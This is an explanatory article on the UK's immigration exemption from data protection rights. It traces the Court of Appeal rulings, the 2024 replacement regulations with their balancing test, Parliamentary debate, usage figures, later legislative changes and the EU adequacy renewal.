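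Singh's third principle was that Parliament must have a real part in approving the safeguards. Article 23 of the UK GDPR now gives the Secretary of State the power to restrict rights, but Article 23(3) allows the minister to use it only by making regulations, which both Houses must approve. If the safeguards were in a policy document, a minister could weaken or remove them after Parliament had approved the exemption, without seeking its approval again. For Singh, this was the fundamental reason the 2022 version failed.

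He accused the Secretary of State of promising Parliament additional safeguards while refusing to say what they were. That is a little unfair, since the Home Office had published a draft of the policy document alongside the regulations. But members could not hold the department to the draft, and Foster had told them to expect it to change. Parliament's control over regulations is also limited, as Hamwee's complaints about the procedure show, but a minister who wants to change regulations must at least return for another vote.

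### Why a duty to "have regard" was not enough

Eardley accepted that the safeguards had to be in the legislation, and said he was not relying on the contents of the policy document to fill any gap. He therefore had to argue that the duties relating to the document were themselves the safeguards. These duties required the Secretary of State to have such a document, publish it, review it and have regard to it, and required officials to record their decisions and normally inform the person.

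The regulations did not specify what protections the document had to contain. It only had to "explain" whatever policies and processes the Home Office had, so a thin document would have satisfied the regulations as well as a thorough one. Saini thought this wording encouraged a general document over a detailed one, and Singh agreed.

Eardley compared the document with the "appropriate policy document" that organisations must have before they process some kinds of sensitive data. Both courts rejected the comparison because the rule on sensitive data requires "suitable and specific measures", while Article 23(2) requires the regulations themselves to contain specific provisions.

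The two judgments differ on how much the words "have regard" mattered. Saini called the duty "soft", meaning that an official who had properly considered the policy could lawfully do the opposite of what it recommended, and a person could not sue for breach of data rights merely because the official had not followed it. On appeal, Eardley cited a 2007 case about the postal regulator, in which Mr Justice Collins had said that a body under a similar duty would need "very good reasons indeed" to depart from its published policy.

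Singh called this argument "something of a red herring" because the government did not rely on the document's contents, so it made no difference how firmly officials had to follow them. He took the same view of an argument about whether the regulations should have required publication on the government's website. His reasoning is less favourable to the government than Saini's, because a stronger duty to follow the policy would not have saved the exemption. Saini did suggest a legally binding code approved by Parliament as an alternative to putting everything in regulations.

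### The unpublished note on risks

Article 23(2)(g) requires provision on the risks to people's rights and freedoms. All sides agreed on appeal that this did not have to be in the regulations. They relied on the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, which allow a legislator to put its assessment of the risks in an explanatory memorandum. The Home Office's memorandum said that the prejudice test already dealt with the matter and that officials had taken the risks into account, but it did not identify the risks.

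The government pointed instead to an internal "Rationale and Reasoning Note". The Home Office had not published it, so Parliament could not have considered it. The only version from before the regulations, dated 6 September 2021, mentioned no risks to rights outside the GDPR. Later versions did, but the first was dated 27 January 2022, the day after Foster signed the regulations. A government witness, Christophe Prince, said that the later versions recorded what the department had thought all along. Singh replied that, even if that was true, nobody had told Parliament when it voted.

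These other rights matter because a missing record can affect much more than a person's privacy. Someone might need the record to argue in an appeal that deportation would expose them to torture, or to show that they had been a victim of trafficking. Both judges left the drafting of the provision to the government, but they accepted the Commissioner's submission that the Home Office should expressly recognise the possible effects on rights under the European Convention on Human Rights and the Refugee Convention, and the person's possible vulnerability. Saini favoured a statutory direction to consider these matters in every case, while Singh accepted that a proper explanatory memorandum could be enough.

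### What the government won

The government's main argument for a policy document was that immigration work is too varied and changeable for detailed rules. Singh agreed that officials needed flexibility but said the drafters could provide it in the legislation itself. He quoted a 2022 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *Ligue des droits humains*, which allows a law to limit rights in terms open enough to fit different situations and changing circumstances. Saini had similarly noted that many areas of state regulation have detailed and flexible rules with statutory force.

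The government did better on the exemption's purpose. Nobody disputed that it had a legitimate aim, and Singh accepted that it served important public interests. Both courts held that "effective immigration control" was clear enough. Saini noted that another immigration statute used the phrase without difficulty, and he could not see how to define it more narrowly when the situations it covered varied so much. The Home Office could therefore keep the broad purpose that the groups had opposed since 2018.

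It also did not have to set storage periods. Saini reasoned that Article 23 does not allow any exemption from the rule against keeping data longer than necessary, and that this exemption lasts only as long as the risk of prejudice. Jaffey objected on appeal that nothing required the Home Office to review a restriction after imposing it. Singh answered that the ordinary storage rule still applied and that a person could make a new access request, which officials would have to judge afresh. The right to ask again is a weaker safeguard than a review, because someone the Home Office has not told about a restriction has little reason to make another request.

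Singh declined to decide whether the balancing test had to be explicit, which he thought neither necessary nor advisable. The lack of safeguards was enough to make the 2022 version unlawful. Eardley had also warned that many other exemptions in Schedule 2 use the same "likely to prejudice" formula, and that Saini's reasoning could cast doubt on the duty to balance that courts had read into it.

### A second suspension

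The exemption had stayed in force throughout. Saini had suspended his declaration for three months, and before that period ended Singh put the order on hold until the appeal was over. The government also complained that Saini had given it little more than a day to respond on the length of the suspension. Singh thought more time would have been preferable, although by then the point no longer mattered in practice because of the appeal.

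After the November hearing, the government asked for about six months to replace the exemption. Prince said that four to five months might be possible if the Commissioner and the parliamentary authorities moved quickly. In April he had given three months as the minimum. He now explained that he had chosen that timetable to avoid a period without any exemption, and that it left too little time to consider the judgment properly.

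The groups and the Commissioner both opposed anything longer than three months. The Commissioner said that the Home Office should already have worked out its preferred options, that his office knew the issues well, and that consultation with it could be very short, as it had been in 2021. Parliament would also probably speed up its procedures to meet a court deadline.

Singh accepted these arguments and allowed three months from the judgment. The power to suspend was exceptional, and the court had now found the exemption unlawful twice. The government must also have been considering possible defeat since at least 9 May, when Singh gave it permission to appeal. The government could apply to the court for more time if something unexpected happened.

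## The 2024 exemption and what has happened since

The Home Office's replacement regulations, *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* (2024), came into force on 8 March 2024, three days before the court's second deadline. They kept the exemption's purposes, the list of rights it can restrict and the rule that only the Secretary of State may use it. They abolished the policy document and wrote the conditions for using the exemption into the Act itself.

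Under the new paragraph 4A, officials must decide case by case and separately for each right they might restrict. A good reason for refusing to show somebody a record does not automatically justify refusing to erase it. Officials must also decide afresh every time they consider a restriction, so they cannot rely on an earlier refusal to settle a later request. This gives legal force to Lord Justice Singh's point that a person could always ask again, but it does not oblige officials to reopen an old refusal without a new request.

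In each decision, officials must consider all the circumstances, including any relevant vulnerability of the person and all their rights and freedoms, including those under the European Convention on Human Rights. They must also consider the UK's obligations under the Refugee Convention and the Council of Europe's convention against trafficking, the Home Office's duty regarding children's welfare, and the need to comply with the UK GDPR. The 2022 version did not mention any of these.

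Officials may then restrict a right only if:

- honouring it would create a substantial risk of prejudice to immigration control;
- that risk outweighs the risk that the restriction would harm the person's interests; and
- the restriction is necessary and proportionate to the risks in the particular case.

The words "substantial risk" may add little, because the High Court had already read "likely" as requiring a very significant and weighty chance of prejudice. The comparison with the person's interests is a clearer gain. The High Court had wanted an express balancing test, but the Court of Appeal had not decided whether one was needed, so the government went further than the final judgment required.

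Paragraph 4B keeps the 2022 duties to record each use of the exemption and normally tell the person about it, with the same wide exception.

### One request under the three versions

A hypothetical example shows what changed. A woman who lives in Britain with her husband and their child applies to extend her visa and asks the Home Office for her file. Most of the file is her own forms and letters. It also contains a watchlist entry, based on an anonymous tip, that records a suspicion that the marriage is a sham and officers' plan to interview the couple separately.

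Under the 2018 version, the official had to ask whether showing her the entry would be likely to prejudice immigration control. It probably would, because the couple could rehearse their answers, so the official could withhold the entry and release the rest. Paragraph 4 did not require the Home Office to record its reasons or tell her it had used the exemption.

The 2022 version would probably have produced the same redaction. The official would have had to consider the policy document, write down the reasons and tell the woman about the decision unless doing so might alert her. The policy document told staff to weigh her rights against the harm, but an official could depart from that instruction after properly considering it.

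Under the 2024 version, the law requires the official to weigh her interests and to consider the child's welfare, the family's right to a private and family life, and any sign that she is vulnerable, such as evidence that her husband is controlling her. The official may well still be entitled to withhold the entry before the interview. If she also asks the Home Office to erase the entry, it must decide that request separately.

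The difference grows after the interview, when the couple can no longer rehearse for it. If the Home Office has refused the visa because of the tip, she also needs the entry to appeal. If she asks again, the official must consider the request afresh, and a court could overturn a refusal that ignored the child or failed to weigh her need for the record. But she may not know there is anything to ask for, because all three versions could leave her unaware of the entry. Telling her that the Home Office had withheld part of the file might have alerted her to the investigation.

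### "I thought that was the point"

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had supported the two groups on the main defects in the 2022 version, but it accepted the replacement. Keaney, a deputy commissioner, told the Home Office in a letter, *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024*, that the draft satisfied both the Court of Appeal's judgment and Article 23(2). Keaney welcomed the balancing test and the end of the policy document, and urged the department to train its staff in the changes.

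The two groups had less success with their own suggestions. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister in the Lords, said on 5 March 2024 that the government had agreed to give details of storage periods in the explanatory memorandum (Hansard, 2024). It refused to change how the ICO oversees the exemption because it considered the existing system robust. It also refused to specify in the legislation what the Home Office must say when it tells people that it has used the exemption. This second refusal matters because a vague notice gives its recipient little to challenge.

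In the Commons a week earlier, Labour's Alex Norris had asked whether the campaigners were broadly content and whether the litigation was over. Tom Pursglove, the immigration minister, said he was confident that the regulations fully addressed the court's objections but could not rule out another claim, according to Hansard. John McDonnell, also of Labour, asked whether all the parties had agreed to the wording of the balancing test and how Parliament would monitor it. When McDonnell pressed for an answer, Pursglove replied that he had already sat down.

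Ministers described the court's objections as "two technical deficiencies" and said that the regulations spelled out safeguards officials already applied. The Home Office produced no new impact assessment because, it said, the regulations did not substantively alter the safeguards. Baroness Hamwee, who had opposed the exemption since 2017, told the Lords she had thought that altering the safeguards was the point of the regulations.

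The government's position is consistent if officials were already balancing the two sides in every case, as the policy document instructed. If they were, the new test should make little difference to how often the Home Office withholds data. The test still changes the law, because an official who skips the balancing exercise now breaks a binding rule.

Lord Clement-Jones asked what had happened to people whose data the Home Office had withheld under the two unlawful versions, and what redress they had. Sharpe had no data on them and pointed to the ICO. When asked, he said he imagined people could not go to the Home Office directly, although Pursglove had told the Commons that they could complain to the department, go to the ICO or sue. Sharpe confirmed that the records of decisions would not be public, though the ICO could ask to see them.

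### How often the Home Office uses it

Sharpe said the Home Office used the exemption "not very often". He then said it had applied the exemption to around 70% of subject access requests about immigration, citizenship and the Border Force in the year to October 2023. He and Pursglove both said that in the vast majority of these cases the department had blacked out only a small amount of data.

That figure is close to the 66% for the first five months of the 2022 version and to Open Rights Group's figure of up to 72% for 2021. Requests may not have been counted in quite the same way each time, but the figures do not suggest that the policy document reduced use of the exemption. Hamwee said that solicitors had been unable to find out "what the Home Office thought it knew" about their clients.

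The 2024 version should somewhat reduce how often the Home Office uses the exemption. Routinely hiding whether somebody is on the Warnings Index is harder to defend now that officials must weigh each person's circumstances, although the department could argue that any exception would help listed people work out that they are on it. The Home Office does not appear to have published usage figures for the period since March 2024, and nobody seems to have challenged the exemption in court again.

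The ICO's guidance tells officials not to apply the exemption "in a blanket fashion" and describes the threshold for the prejudice test as high. Officials should comply with requests as far as possible, consider in every case whether the person's rights override the risk, and document their reasoning. Sharpe told the Lords that the Home Office was reviewing its own guidance and training but did not expect to make substantive changes.

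People who ask for their files also face delays. In August 2026 the Home Office warned on its page for applicants, UK Visas and Immigration's *Request copies of your personal immigration and borders information* (2014), that requests may take longer than the published processing times. In May it had cut the time for sending supporting documents from 15 days to seven.

On 25 November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over errors in its border watchlist data. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) explains that the department replaced its border information system with Helios on 2 October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. In Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and the Home Office had not set up a dedicated way to report errors. It had also told staff to leave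 personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system for border officers in October 2025. By March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Some errors had led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. The ICO did not connect any of this with the immigration exemption, which has never removed the right to correction. But the case shows that watchlist errors were still common enough to matter, which is a reason people might want to see their own entries.

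Open Rights Group has meanwhile turned to the Home Office's use of artificial intelligence. Its *New report* (2026), published on 27 October, describes tools that summarise asylum interviews, prioritise immigration cases and flag possible sham marriages with a red or green light. The group says officials routinely cite national security to refuse freedom of information requests about such tools, or redact their answers until they are meaningless. This is a different obstacle from the immigration exemption, because freedom of information law covers what public bodies are doing in general. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP who wrote a foreword to the report, said asylum seekers need to know when the Home Office has used AI in their case so that they can challenge mistakes.

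### Can anyone challenge the other exemptions?

The two groups' victories might have led to challenges to the many other exemptions in Schedule 2. But both victories depended on the UK GDPR's priority over the Data Protection Act. *Fundamental changes to the UK GDPR* (Duhs, 2024) notes this about the 2021 judgment. Parliament ended that priority through the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023, with effect from the end of 2023, less than three weeks after the groups' second win in the Court of Appeal.

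The 2023 Act also requires courts to read the UK GDPR, as far as possible, in a way that fits with domestic statutes. Where they cannot, the domestic statute prevails. Bates Wells, the law firm where Duhs is a partner, concluded in *Clear evidence of falling data protection standards in the UK* that nobody could now challenge another Schedule 2 exemption for lacking the safeguards in Article 23(2), because the exemption would prevail over the article. A claimant could ask for an "incompatibility order" under the 2023 Act, which lets a court limit the effects of such a conflict, but the firm thought this a less certain remedy.

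As a result, the immigration exemption, which campaigners had singled out as dangerous, now has far more detailed safeguards than the exemptions for crime, tax and many regulatory functions. As an example, Bates Wells said a pensioner asking for data about pension payments would have less protection than somebody asking for an immigration file.

Clement-Jones put the firm's argument to the Lords in the March 2024 debate. Sharpe replied that he could not comment because he "did not really understand it". In December 2024, during debates on another data bill, Clement-Jones proposed extending the immigration safeguards to most of the other exemptions. He left out those for journalism, research and archiving because they already had detailed safeguards. He said the Court of Appeal's judgment made it clear that most of the Schedule 2 exemptions fell short of Article 23(2) (Hansard, 2024). That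 was his own inference, since the court had not examined them, but it was a reasonable one for exemptions that contain little beyond a prejudice test. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, asked peers not to press their amendments. She said the government already had a power to amend the exemptions, but did not say in the debate whether it should use it.

That bill became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), which partly restored the old hierarchy. Section 106 has three relevant effects:

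- A law passed or made on or after 20 August 2025 that requires or authorises data processing does not override data protection law unless it expressly says so.
- Older laws that require or authorise processing keep the relationship with data protection law that they had before the 2023 Act.
- Older laws that restrict disclosure, or authorise somebody to withhold information, likewise keep their former relationship with people's data rights.

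Parliament backdated the protection against older laws to 1 January 2024 to prevent a gap. But the rule on withholding information expressly excludes the Data Protection Act's own exemptions, including those in Schedule 2. Refusing access means withholding information, so Bates Wells's conclusion still appears to hold for the right of access, which mattered most in the immigration cases.

The position is less certain for some other rights. Section 183B of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), which deals with older laws that authorise processing, contains no such exclusion. It covers laws that authorise processing indirectly, including "by removing restrictions on processing personal data". An exemption from the right to object arguably removes such a restriction, because it lets a controller continue processing when it would otherwise have to stop. The government could answer that Parliament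 dealt with exemptions elsewhere in the same section and deliberately left them out of this provision. No court appears to have decided the point.

A different argument may also remain against exemptions that ministers make or amend by regulations, as they did with the immigration exemption in 2022 and 2024. Ministers have only the powers that Parliament gives them, and their power to restrict data rights comes from Article 23. A court could arguably strike down regulations that exceeded that power without giving the UK GDPR priority over an Act of Parliament. This argument would not apply to the exemptions that Parliament itself wrote in 2018, which make up most of the schedule.

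### Data transfers from the EU

The immigration exemption also affected the flow of data from the EU to the UK. The GDPR allows organisations to send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately, which means to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission made this decision for the UK in June 2021, but left out data that organisations transferred for UK immigration control or that otherwise fell within the exemption. Senders in the EU needed another legal basis for those transfers.

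The gap exists because the Court of Appeal had found the exemption unlawful only a month before the Commission's decision, which referred to the case.

The 2021 decision was due to expire in June 2025, and the Commission extended it by six months while Parliament finished the new data law. Bates Wells and Clement-Jones had warned that falling standards could put the arrangement at risk. In its October 2025 opinion on the draft renewal, the European Data Protection Board also asked the Commission to look further at the effects of the 2023 Act.

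The Commission nevertheless renewed the decision on 19 December 2025 and extended it to immigration data. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) says that the exclusion was "no longer justified". Recital 37 cites the requirements to make separate and fresh decisions, consider people's rights and vulnerabilities, keep records, give notice and carry out the balancing exercise, as well as the restriction of the exemption to the Home Office. The Commission also relied on the case law and the ICO's guidance, and considered the conditions "very similar" to those in EU law.

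The government thus benefited from safeguards it had twice argued in court it did not need. In its reasoning on the exemption, however, the Commission discussed the rules and guidance but gave no figures for how often the Home Office withholds data. It also noted that the general rule protecting people's rights from other laws does not cover the Data Protection Act's own restrictions on those rights, but did not treat this as a reason to refuse renewal.
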